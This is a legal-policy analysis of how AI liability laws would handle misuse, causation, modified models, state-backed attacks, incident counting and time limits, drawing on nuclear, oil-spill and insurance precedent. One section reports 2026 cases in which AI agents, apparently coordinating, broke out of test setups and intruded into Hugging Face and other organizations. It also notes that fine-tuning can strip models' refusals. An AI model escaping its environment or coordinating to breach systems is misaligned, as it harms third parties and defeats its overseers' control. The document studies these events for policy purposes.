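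The two main treaties, the Paris and Vienna Conventions, are slightly more specific. They exempt an operator from liability for damage directly due to "an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection". Neither lists terrorism or sabotage as a defense, so the operator must pay the victims even if its security was good. It may then try to recover the money from the individual who intended the damage. A large attack by an armed rebel group could still lead to a dispute over whether it was terrorism or insurrection.

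A war exception limits an operator's liability for harm it cannot reasonably prevent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require reactor owners to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. The exception also leaves victims without the scheme's money when their losses may be greatest.

Even where sabotage is covered, a victim's claim may be hard to prove. American courts take their rules from state law after an ordinary nuclear incident, so a reactor owner could try the same defense as the fertilizer manufacturers. The owner loses that defense after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because defendants give up defenses based on "unforeseeable intervening causes", including the conduct of a third person, under the standard agreements that the NRC prescribes.

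The American scheme may also protect the criminal. The U.S. Code extends it to "any other person who may be liable", which, read literally, includes a saboteur whom the victims sue. The cap limits the combined liability of everyone the scheme protects. This matters little in practice because few saboteurs could pay billions of dollars, but an AI law with the same wording could cap the damages owed by a wealthy company that deliberately misused a model.

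Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear law to argue that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems "even if misused by others". They describe nuclear operators as liable for third parties' acts if security was inadequate. Described that way, the precedent supports liability for a developer with poor security but not for one that took every reasonable precaution. The nuclear treaties would support holding both liable, because they make operators liable for sabotage even when their security was adequate.

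### Whether an AI trigger should cover misuse

Excluding misuse would leave out much of the catastrophic risk that the regime is supposed to cover. Biological attacks normally have a human attacker, as do many cyberattacks. The attacker may be dead, unidentified or unable to pay, which leaves the developer as the only defendant with money. An exclusion would also make victims argue about whether an AI agent acted on its own or followed a criminal's instructions, and their compensation could depend on the answer.

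Including misuse in the definition would make a developer pay for crimes that it tried to prevent. If the price of this liability did not depend on how good the developer's safeguards were, it would have less reason to improve them. Insurers might respond by requiring closer surveillance of users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. They might also refuse to cover developers that publish their models, because no one can cut off a criminal's access to a model once the criminal has a copy.

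A cap could also protect a developer that was careless. Suppose an attacker uses a model to cause $30 billion of damage, and the regime would pay $10 billion without proof of fault. If the developer can pay the full $30 billion, the expected recovery under ordinary tort law is:

expected recovery = chance of winning × $30 billion

As a group, the victims do better under the regime if their chance of winning in court is below one in three. The fertilizer cases suggest that their chance could be much lower, though an obvious failure of safeguards would raise it. If the developer has only $5 billion, the victims do better under the regime even if they are certain to win in court. This calculation assumes that the law bars the developer from using the intervening crime as a defense, since otherwise the victims might accept the cap and still lose.

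Trout does not say whether his proposed regime would cover misuse, but he includes chemical and biological threats among the possible criteria, which suggests that it could. He would remove most defenses about the developer's fault. An intervening crime, however, is usually a defense about causation, so a drafter who wanted the regime to cover misuse would need to remove that defense explicitly, as the NRC's agreements do.

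After the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the liability of the World Trade Center's owners to their insurance coverage. The judge in *In Re September 11 Litigation* recognized that the owners owed the occupants a duty of care, partly because they did not face unlimited liability under the statute. A cap may therefore make judges more willing to hold a company responsible for failing to prevent a crime. Congress could identify the attacks by their date, but it could not identify an AI disaster this way in a law written beforehand.

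A compromise would cover misuse only if the developer's safeguards failed. This would spare careful developers but bring back the dispute about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid. Any safeguard that a criminal gets around has failed in one sense, so the law would also have to define how good a safeguard must be.

### From "caused" to "materially enabled"

The law must also specify the link between the model and the harm. Under ordinary tort law, a defendant is generally liable only if the harm would not have happened without their conduct, known as the but-for test, and the connection was close enough. SB3444 covers harm "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. California's SB 53 covers the risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Because SB 53 includes storage, a catastrophe could qualify even if it began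 with a thief copying the model from the developer's servers.

None of these words has a precise threshold, and neither text defines "materially". The table applies the tests to two hypothetical attackers who release the same nerve agent.

| Test | Novice who could not have made the agent without the model | Trained chemist who finishes a month sooner with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm have happened anyway? | No, so the model meets the test | Probably yes, so the model fails the test |
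| "Caused", in the ordinary tort sense | Uncertain, because the crime may break the connection | Probably not |
| "Materially enabled" | Probably | Arguable |
| "Materially contributed" | Probably | Arguable, but easier to show than enabling |

The chemist's case could change if the police would have caught him during the extra month, because then the attack would not have happened without the model. To prove this, the victims would need evidence about an investigation that never took place.

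In a capped regime with strict liability, the phrase "materially enabled" lets people claim from the fund even if they might never have proved causation in court. Under SB3444, a developer that wanted the shield would have to argue that its model materially enabled a massacre, which is hard to reconcile with its other defense, that the attacker could have found the information anywhere.

### A laboratory trial of AI assistance

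Experiments can measure how often a model makes the difference between success and failure, but they give a court only limited help in deciding whether it did so for one attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or the internet without LLMs. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

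The main measure was whether a participant completed the core workflow. Of those with access to the models, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis, the researchers combined the data and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

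A court could convert such a ratio into the chance that a successful attacker needed the model. If R is the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it, and the model never turns a success into a failure, then:

chance that the model made the difference = (R − 1) ÷ R, when R is more than 1

With R at 1.4, the answer is about 29 percent, which falls short of the usual civil standard that a claim be more likely true than not. At the top of the range, 2.62, the answer is about 62 percent, which would meet the standard. At the bottom, the model would have made success less likely. The experiment is therefore compatible with victims winning or losing.

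So few people completed the workflow that the trial could have missed a real effect on the main measure. It also tested novices, while a real attacker might have a doctorate, helpers or years to practice. A result for a typical task may not hold for the whole workflow, because one difficult step can prevent someone from completing it.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable, so it is weak evidence about an attack with a current model. Developers also assess their own models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and both kept similar safeguards on later flagship models. Being unable to rule this out is a sensible reason for precautions, but it does not show that a particular attacker would have failed without a model's help.

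Conversation logs would add evidence about the individual attacker. They might show that he had failed at a step for weeks, asked the model about it and succeeded the next day. They cannot show whether he would have solved the problem without the model, by searching the internet or asking a colleague. The "materially enabled" test avoids some of this difficulty because victims could rely on the help the model actually gave.

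### Stolen and modified models

Criminals may use a model that its developer no longer controls. They can steal its weights, or download them if the developer has published them. Further training, called fine-tuning, can then remove the model's refusals or teach it something new. At some point the modified copy should count as someone else's model, but it isn't obvious where drafters should set that point.

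SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, used computing power to help decide when a fine-tuned copy became a new model. A copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations still counted as a derivative of the original. Fine-tuning with at least that much, at a cost of more than $10 million, generally created a new model with a new responsible developer. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

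Removing safeguards takes far less computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with one trillion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. This is 1/500,000 of the SB 1047 threshold, so under the bill a terrorist who stripped out every refusal would still be using the original developer's model. That result makes sense if the dangerous knowledge was in the model from the start, but less sense if the terrorist added it with a small set of secret laboratory data.

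Under a test based on ability, the original developer would remain responsible for the harm if the original model, with its refusals removed, could have given the same help. The modifier would be responsible if the modification supplied the crucial ability. Investigators could check this for a published model because they can download the original, but they would have more trouble if the attacker had destroyed the modified copy.

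SB3444 does not address modified models. The Illinois General Assembly text defines a developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. A person who only fine-tunes one may not qualify, so the liability shield could protect the original company but not the person who modified its model. The bill requires a developer's safety protocol to explain how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, but this requirement does not cover weights the developer has chosen to publish.

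The original Vienna Convention on nuclear liability is a precedent for handling model theft. It allowed claims against an operator over stolen nuclear material for up to 20 years after the theft. But a thief who sells uranium no longer has it, while stolen model weights can be copied thousands of times, and the developer's liability could grow with each copy.

Tying responsibility to the source of the dangerous ability is more defensible than having the trigger exclude or include all modified copies of a model, though it would require more evidence. Excluding them all would let a developer escape the regime by publishing its weights, and even the smallest change by an attacker would deprive the victims of compensation. A developer would have to insure against anything that anyone might build from its model if the trigger included every modified copy.

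### State-backed attacks and the lesson of NotPetya

A war exclusion for AI would have to deal with attacks that governments carry out in secret and in peacetime. Insurers faced this problem with NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled computers around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018. The American drug company Merck lost more than 40,000 machines and estimated the damage at about $1.4 billion.

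Merck claimed under property insurance that covered all risks except those listed in the policies. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, and that an attack on the software of a company uninvolved in any armed conflict did not qualify, even if a hostile government was responsible. About $700 million of coverage was still in dispute. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court decided the case.

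The ruling suggests that a general exclusion for "acts of war" would not cover most state-backed hacking. If a foreign intelligence service used an AI agent to shut down an American power grid in peacetime, a liability regime with the same exception as American nuclear law might therefore still cover the harm. Another court could read a federal statute differently, since courts resolve doubts about an insurance exclusion in the policyholder's favor.

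Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had already required more specific wording before the New Jersey ruling. In August 2022 it told its insurers that standalone cyber policies beginning or renewing from March 31, 2023 must exclude losses from war, declared or not, and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy must also make clear whether it covers computers outside the affected country, and give a "robust basis" for attributing an attack to a state.

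Under these minimum requirements, a court might find that NotPetya significantly impaired Ukraine's ability to function, because the country's banks and public services suffered badly. A company with computers in Kyiv could then lose coverage, while one with computers in New Jersey could keep it if its policy protected computers outside Ukraine. Some insurers use broader exclusions that remove coverage for every loss from a state's cyber operation.

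The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, published model clauses with different rules for attributing an attack to a state. Under the 2021 versions, attribution depended mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and did not have to pay. If the government took too long or made no decision, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence. Under the 2023 revisions, the insurer and the policyholder must consider "objectively reasonable" evidence, which may include a government's statement, and the insurer still has the burden of proof. An alternative set of clauses omits the attribution rules.

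These rules would be risky in a compensation scheme for AI disasters. A government may stay silent about an attack to protect its spies or avoid a diplomatic crisis, and victims with hospital bills cannot wait eight months for an announcement. If the government also had to contribute to the fund, it would have a financial reason to blame a foreign state.

The statute and the required insurance would also need the same exclusion for state-backed misuse. If the law made a developer liable for such misuse but its insurer excluded it, victims would depend on the developer's own money for compensation. A legislature could avoid this by requiring insurers to cover every incident that meets the trigger, or by compensating victims of state-backed misuse from public funds.

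## When many harms count as one incident

Suppose a cap limits payments to $15 billion per incident, and a frontier model contributes to four waves of harm in one year, each costing $10 billion. If the four waves count as one incident, the victims share $15 billion and recover 37.5 percent of their losses. If they count as four, each wave stays below the cap and the victims recover all their losses. The aggregation rule, which decides whether several harms count as one incident, therefore changes the victims' total recovery by $25 billion.

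In general, if the law divides the harm into incidents with losses L₁, L₂ and so on, and each incident has the same cap C, then:

total recovery = (the smaller of L₁ and C) + (the smaller of L₂ and C) + …

Dividing an incident never lowers this total and often raises it.

A harm threshold can reverse the result. Suppose the regime covers only incidents that cost at least $1 billion, and criminals use one model to commit 50 frauds of $200 million each. The frauds qualify if they count as one incident, because together they cost $10 billion. If they count separately, none qualifies, and the victims must rely on ordinary tort law, which has no cap but also no guaranteed fund. The victims' lawyers might therefore want the frauds to count as one incident for the threshold and as 50 for the cap. A statute could allow this, but then the cap would limit very little. With 500 such frauds, the insurer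 would owe $100 billion.

### Harm with the same origin

Tanker owners are liable for oil spills up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (Centre for International Law, 2020), which sets this rule, defines an incident as any occurrence, "or series of occurrences having the same origin", that causes pollution damage or creates a grave and imminent threat of it. The nuclear treaties use the same phrase.

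If a tanker with a cracked hull leaks oil in three ports, the crack is the origin of all three spills, so one limit applies to the owner's total liability. If the crew makes a different mistake with the valves in each port, there seem to be three origins and three limits. The owner's lawyers could reply that all the mistakes came from poor training, which would mean one origin and one limit.

The best-documented decisions on this definition concern whether a threat qualifies as an incident, rather than how many incidents occurred. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds pay victims when the shipowner's liability limit is too low. In IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1999), their committee found that a ship's critical condition and the weather at the time created a grave and imminent threat. The event therefore qualified as an incident, but the committee did not need to decide how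 many incidents there were.

Treating many harms as one series also affects how long victims have to sue. Under the treaty, as quoted by the IOPC Funds (2020), victims must sue within three years of the damage and within six years of the incident. For a series, the six years run from the first occurrence. If an AI law copied this rule and treated every misuse of a model as one series, a person harmed seven years after the first misuse would lose the right to sue before suffering any harm.

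A series may also involve several companies. A 1989 convention on moving dangerous goods by land, which never took effect, would have made the carrier at the time of the first occurrence liable for the whole series (text kept by the University of Oregon). That rule is simple to apply when a truckload of chemicals changes hands, but with AI it could make the first company to deploy a flawed model pay for harm at every company that deployed it later.

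### Losses within a fixed number of hours

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against storms and other disasters that produce thousands of claims at once. These contracts often contain an hours clause, which limits one event to the losses that occur within a set period, commonly 72 hours for a windstorm and 168 hours for many other disasters. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts and divide a longer disaster into several events, as long as the periods do not overlap.

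Suppose an insurer bears the first $100 million of each event and its reinsurer pays up to the next $400 million. A six-day storm costs $800 million, half of it in each three-day period. If the storm counts as one event, the reinsurer pays $400 million. If it counts as two, the reinsurer pays $300 million for each, or $600 million in all. If the same storm costs only $150 million, the reinsurer pays $50 million for one event but nothing for two, because each half costs $75 million and falls short of the $100 million threshold. Here too, the cap gives the insurer a reason to count two events, while the threshold gives it a reason to count one.

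English courts applied an hours clause to the COVID-19 pandemic in 2024. Covéa Insurance had paid nurseries that closed in March 2020, and its reinsurer, UnipolSai, argued that only income lost within 168 hours counted. The courts held that a nursery suffered its loss when it had to close, so if the closure fell within the 168 hours, the income lost in later months counted too. They also accepted that a catastrophe need not be sudden or violent.

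An AI law with a similar clause would be easy to apply to an attack that spreads in a day. A hospital that lost its records in the tenth hour could claim for months of disruption as part of the same incident, though a loss in the eightieth hour might count as part of a second incident. The clause would work badly for steady harm. If a model gave dangerous medical advice throughout a year, 168-hour periods would produce at least 52 incidents. At $15 billion each, the caps would add up to $780 billion, and each week's harm might be too small to qualify for a cap.

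### One attack on the World Trade Center or two

In July 2001 Silverstein Properties, which had just leased the World Trade Center, obtained about $3.5 billion of property insurance "per occurrence" from about two dozen insurers. Two months later, hijackers flew one aircraft into each tower, sixteen minutes apart. The losses far exceeded $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could collect up to $7 billion if the attacks counted as two occurrences.

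The number of occurrences in the World Trade Center attack depended on the wording each insurer had accepted. Only one insurer had issued a final policy before the attack. According to vLex's *Sr Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center* (2006), the litigation covered more than thirty contracts, and the courts had to determine what each insurer and the leaseholder meant by "occurrence".

In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), reproduced by OpenJurist, a federal appeals court considered whether the two plane crashes at the World Trade Center were one insured occurrence or two. Several insurers had relied on a draft from the leaseholder's broker that defined an occurrence as all losses due to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", regardless of how long they took or how far they spread. The court held that two crashes under a single plan were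 at least a series of similar causes, so these insurers owed the policy limit only once. Another insurer, Travelers, had used a form that did not define "occurrence". The court found that reasonable people could count either one attack or two crashes under that form, and left the question to a jury.

Two juries then reached opposite results about the same attack. In 2004 the first jury found nearly half of the insurers liable for only one limit, according to Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court uphold WTC verdicts* (2006). The second jury found that the attack was two occurrences under the contracts of nine other insurers. Bagli (2004) reported that this verdict was worth up to $2.2 billion, double what those nine had insured. Insurance Journal reported a total of about $4.6 billion when the appeals court upheld the verdicts in October 2006, five years after the attack.

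A rule that counts effects instead of causes still has to specify which effects count. Derrington's *Occurrences* describes two impacts, two later collapses, and the destruction of other buildings, so counting effects would not necessarily have produced a total of two incidents.

The judges in the 2003 case also explained why liability insurance may need a different rule from property insurance. A property owner chooses its coverage and can negotiate the wording, but the strangers who sue a careless company had no part in its insurance contract. Courts therefore consider the need to compensate them, and finding several occurrences makes more money available. New York courts look at "the event for which the insured is held liable", not at earlier causes. In one case, heavy rain brought down two badly built walls 50 minutes apart. The builder was liable for the walls and not for the rain, so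 the court counted two accidents.

A chain of mishaps can count as several accidents even when one leads to the next. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a truck whose dump box hit a highway overpass and fell onto the road, where two vehicles separately struck it. All three collisions happened within about half an hour, but the court found three accidents because the insurance policy had no wording that combined them. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent disabled a power station and two factories then had chemical leaks, a law that left "incident" undefined might result in three separate caps.

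### Identical products with the same defect

The European Union's 1985 Product Liability Directive came closest to a rule for harm from many copies of the same product. Article 16 let each member state limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by "identical items with the same defect". The limit could not be lower than 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Germany set its limit at €85 million and reduced every claim in proportion if the total exceeded it.

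This rule applies regardless of when or where the injuries happen. If 10,000 people each suffered a €50,000 injury from the same defect, their claims would total €500 million, but each person would receive €8,500 under the German limit, even if the injuries happened in different cities over several years. The limit does not apply to property damage.

The 2024 directive that replaces the 1985 law drops this option and bars member states from limiting a producer's liability to injured people. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A member state therefore could not use the old rule to cap an injured person's claim over an AI model under the new directive. Earlier products remain under the old law, so the German limit still matters for them.

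"The same defect" can be hard to establish even in a factory product. Boston Scientific companies made pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, and some of the devices might fail early. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat such a device as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormal risk of failure, without proof that the device itself had the fault. The case did not concern Article 16, but a rule like this, which helps victims prove their claims, could also link those claims under one cap.

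Copies of an AI model can be more alike than pacemakers, because every copy of one version has the same weights. But their behavior also depends on the instructions and tools each user supplies, so a bank's chatbot and a hospital's agent might run the same model and fail in unrelated ways. Two successive versions might also fail in the same way despite having different weights.

### How cyber catastrophe bonds count

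Insurers that cover computer attacks also worry about one flaw affecting thousands of clients. Some of them sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The Geneva Association (2026), a research organization for insurers, lists several of these bonds from 2023. Those for Beazley, AXIS and Chubb based payouts on the insurer's own losses "per occurrence", and one for Swiss Re based them on estimated losses across the industry, also per occurrence.

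Under either method, if hackers use the same flaw against 3,000 companies, someone must decide which of those companies' losses belong to one occurrence before comparing the total with the bond's threshold. The full definitions are usually in offering documents that only large investors receive, so they are a poor source of wording for a public statute.

One way to narrow the definition is to choose an event that machines can time. Insurance Insider ILS's *First cyber bond illuminates ILS challenges but next steps in motion* reported that insurers were considering bonds for outages at major cloud providers, with a minimum outage of perhaps eight or ten hours. This minimum differs from an hours clause, which sets the longest period that one event can cover. Beazley has continued to use the broader approach. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) lists a $300 million cyber bond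 that pays according to Beazley's own losses.

An outage test could work if a popular AI service went offline and stopped its customers' business. It would miss most of the disasters that AI legislation addresses, because a model can help with an attack or give dangerous advice while the service runs normally. The test would also be a poor fit for the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, because one faulty update to the company's security software, not an outage at a cloud provider, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

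### Training run, release, flaw, attack or loss

For AI, the law could count incidents at any of five points, from the training of a model to each victim's loss. Suppose the four waves of harm in the opening example came from one model, which a developer trained once and released in two versions. The first two waves involved the first version, and the last two involved the second. One flaw contributed to the first three waves, and a different flaw contributed to the fourth. Each wave was a separate attack. A total of 400,000 victims lost $100,000 each.

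| What the law counts | Incidents | Total recovery with a $15 billion cap | Do the incidents reach a $1 billion threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1 | $15 billion, or 37.5 percent | Yes |
| Release | 2 | $30 billion, or 75 percent | Yes |
| Flaw | 2 | $25 billion, or 62.5 percent | Yes |
| Attack | 4 | $40 billion, or 100 percent | Yes |
| Each victim's loss | 400,000 | Cap never applies | No |

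Counting by release and counting by flaw both give two incidents, but victims recover different amounts. If incidents are counted by release, every victim recovers 75 percent of their losses. If they are counted by flaw, the victims of the first three waves share $15 billion and recover half their losses, while the victims of the fourth recover everything.

A training run is the easiest unit to identify, since a developer has records of when it started and how much computing it used. But defining an incident this way would give a developer one cap for everything a model ever does. Once claims reached the $15 billion cap, the developer would pay no damages for further harm from that model. The developer would lose a financial reason to withdraw the model after the earlier harm had shown that it was dangerous.

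Counting by release has a similar problem if the developer leaves one version in service for years. It also lets the developer influence the number of caps by choosing how often to release a new version. Some models cause harm before any release, and thieves can spread a model that its developer never intended to publish.

A flaw is closer to what the developer did wrong, but a model's flaws do not have clear boundaries. Engineers can often trace a problem in ordinary software to a faulty line of code, whereas a frontier model's tendency to help with dangerous requests may depend on billions of weights. If attackers find one phrasing that defeats the model's safeguards in March and another in June, the developer could call this one weakness and the victims could call it two. A court might ask whether a single repair would have prevented both harms. This test would help if the repair were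 a simple filter, but retraining the whole model could also count as a single repair, and it could remove many unrelated flaws at once.

Counting incidents by attack works better for misuse. A common plan could join several attacks into one incident, as it joined the two crashes under the broker's definition, while a stranger who copied the method a month later would start a new one. But the rule doesn't settle how to count harms that involve no attack, such as when a model slowly corrupts pension records through ordinary errors.

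If each victim's loss is a separate incident, a $15 billion cap limits liability only when one victim loses more than $15 billion. The law would in effect have no cap, and almost no victim would meet a large harm threshold.

Some transport law applies a separate liability limit to each combination of vehicle and event. A draft aviation treaty prepared for the ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, limited the operator's liability "for each aircraft and event". If one attack involved two aircraft, two limits would apply, even if the attack was a single event. An AI law could similarly set a limit for each model and event. It should not set one for each running copy, because a popular model may have millions.

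One incident could fall under several caps if it harms people in more than one country. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on an American model, gives inaccurate health information. If people in five countries followed the same bad advice, each country could apply its own cap to the claims in its courts. There would then be five caps, even if all five countries defined the incident by its origin. Only a treaty or an agreement between the countries could ensure that a single cap covered all the claims.

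### The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches

Two sets of breaches in 2026 show how these rules would apply to real AI systems. The harm was far below any proposed cap, so counting the breaches as one incident or several would not have changed how much anyone could recover.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype it never planned to release. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

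Whether the Hugging Face attack was one incident or hundreds depends on how the agents were connected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find a few agents that broke out separately, or copies that one agent had started. She and her fellow investigators instead found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had formed large teams. That coordination is a strong reason to count the attack as one incident. If 700 agents had each broken in without contact, counting by separate attacks could have given 700 incidents, although counting by common origin might still have given one.

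The incident's limits are less clear. OpenAI traced the agents' behavior to May, more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and that agents also entered other outside systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. Those seven days would fit in one 168-hour period. Under an hours clause, the behavior in May would not count unless it had already caused an outsider a loss, but a rule based on origin might treat it as the start of the incident.

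OpenAI itself decided which events belonged to the Hugging Face incident. It included four accounts on four outside services, but not a few accounts that its models had used in other evaluations. In a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that the company also treated incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular as separate. These distinctions may be sensible for a technical investigation. But if liability were capped per incident, the company would have a financial interest in where it drew them, because counting fewer incidents would lower the maximum it could owe.

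Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. Its July 30 post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, reports three incidents at three organizations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*, the earliest was in April, and the incidents involved three different models. All three incidents happened in test environments that Irregular built. The environments had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

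Anthropic counted three incidents, one for each organization. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) gives details that support other totals. One of the three incidents consisted of four test runs. Another reached 15 systems, although Anthropic counted it as one incident at one company. A single misconfiguration caused all three incidents.

| What the law counts | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
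|---|---|---|
| Common origin in the testing arrangements | Probably 1 | 1 |
| Models | At least 2 | 3 |
| Organizations or services entered | At least 5 | 3 |
| Agents that took part, or test runs | About 700 | At least 6 |

The five in the table are Hugging Face and the four other services. If each of the 15 systems in the Anthropic case had a different owner and every owner had suffered a loss, a count by organization could rise from three to 17.

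The broker's wording from the World Trade Center case would almost certainly combine Anthropic's three incidents, because one misconfiguration is at least a series of similar causes. The New York rule for liability insurance might treat them as separate if a court decided that Anthropic was liable for failing to stop each breach, but it might combine them if the company's only fault was the original misunderstanding. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23. That date would be a natural end point for a single incident, much as the return to normal discharges ended the accident at Three Mile Island.

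### "Single incident" in California and silence in Illinois

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), counts casualties or property losses toward a catastrophic risk only if they arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model". One attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold, but 51 unconnected attacks that each injured one person would not.

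The law does not define what counts as a single incident, so most of the disputes in this section could arise under it. The phrase "involving a frontier model" does not settle them, because an event such as the Hugging Face intrusion can involve several models and still be one incident, and one model can be involved in many incidents. If a legislature used the same phrase to set a cap, courts would have to choose how many incidents to count.

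Illinois SB3444, the liability shield bill, does not require the casualties or losses that make up a "critical harm" to come from one event. A developer could therefore add up the harms its model had caused over several years, provided that each came about in one of the two ways the bill covers.

Suppose AI agents running the same model, with no meaningful human intervention, steal $20 million from each of 50 banks over two years. Under a "single incident" requirement, each theft would probably be too small to qualify unless a common plan or flaw linked them. Under the literal wording of SB3444, the thefts add up to $1 billion, which meets the bill's threshold for property damage. If the developer met the bill's other conditions, all 50 banks would lose their claims against it.

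A court could resist this reading. The bill refers to the creation or use of "a" weapon, which suggests one event at a time, and a judge might doubt that legislators meant to combine unrelated thefts. But the bill's other category, conduct that would be a crime, has no comparable wording. Under the literal reading, a bank's rights would also depend on what happened after its own loss. A bank that won its case in the first year would keep its damages, while one still waiting for trial when the fiftieth theft occurred could receive nothing.

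## Harm that appears late or only in statistics

An AI agent might copy a hospital's files in 2027 without anyone noticing until 2033. A criminal might download a model in 2027 and use it to attack a power company in 2040. In both cases, a legal deadline could end the claim before the victim could sue. A longer deadline would not solve the problem of harm that appears only in statistics. If a chatbot raises the number of people with depression by a tenth, doctors may be unable to tell which patients would have stayed well without it, and no patient could then prove that the chatbot made them ill.

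### Time limits in nuclear law

Laws on when people can sue often combine two time limits. A discovery period starts when the victim learns of the harm or should have learned of it. A long-stop runs from a fixed date, and the claim ends when it expires, even if the victim has not yet learned of the harm. The nuclear treaties count the long-stop from the date of the nuclear incident.

| Regime | Long-stop | Discovery period |
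|---|---|---|
| Original Paris Convention | 10 years from the incident | At least 2 years |
| Original Vienna Convention | 10 years from the incident | At least 3 years |
| Both conventions as amended | 30 years from the incident for death and injury, 10 years for other damage | At least 3 years |
| United States, after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) | None | 3 years |
| United States, after any other nuclear incident | Set by state law | Set by state law |

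Suppose a reactor accident happens in January 2030, and a man learns in January 2045 that it gave him cancer. The original treaties would have ended his claim in 2040. The amended ones give him until January 2048 if his country uses the minimum discovery period. If he instead learned the cause in January 2059, he would have one year before the 30-year limit expired.

The longer limit matters because many cancers take more than ten years to appear after exposure to radiation. However, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the 1963 Vienna Convention* lists only 17 countries that have joined the amended convention. Insurers also dislike the longer period. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, calls 30 years of cover for bodily injury "commercially uninsurable", though a government can still cover the later years itself.

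American law gives victims the most time, but only after an ENO. The U.S. Code (2018) lets the authorities require defendants to give up any defense based on a deadline if the victim sues within three years of when they first knew, or reasonably could have known, of both the injury and its cause. The law also barred suits more than 20 years after the incident until Congress removed that limit in 1988.

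Three Mile Island was not an ENO, so its victims had to meet ordinary state deadlines for suing. Some sued in Mississippi, which allowed more time than Pennsylvania's two years. The 1988 amendments required courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, and in 1996 a federal appeals court held that Pennsylvania's deadline barred those claims.

### When the clock should start for AI

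A nuclear accident usually has an agreed date, but a series of leaks over decades does not. An AI law could count a time limit from any of at least five dates. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March 2027 and releases it in June. In January 2031 an agent running the model deletes an allergy from a patient's medical record. In June 2034 a doctor relies on the record and gives her a drug that injures her. She learns what the agent did in February 2039. The table applies a ten-year limit from each date.

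| Starting date | Limit ends | Time left after she learns the cause |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | March 2037 | None |
| Release | June 2037 | None |
| Harmful act | January 2041 | 23 months |
| Injury | June 2044 | 5 years and 4 months |
| Discovery | February 2049 | 10 years |

Under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers AI software, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The directive's long-stop ends the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer period would not help the power company in the opening example. Its claim over a model released in 2027 would expire in 2037, three years before the attack.

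Counting from release makes more sense for a machine that wears out, since an accident after 20 years may be due to poor maintenance. Model weights do not wear out, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. Developers can reasonably reply that by 2040 an attacker could probably get the same help from many newer models, so the old one may have made little difference. A court could consider that argument when it decides causation, without barring every claim over an old model.

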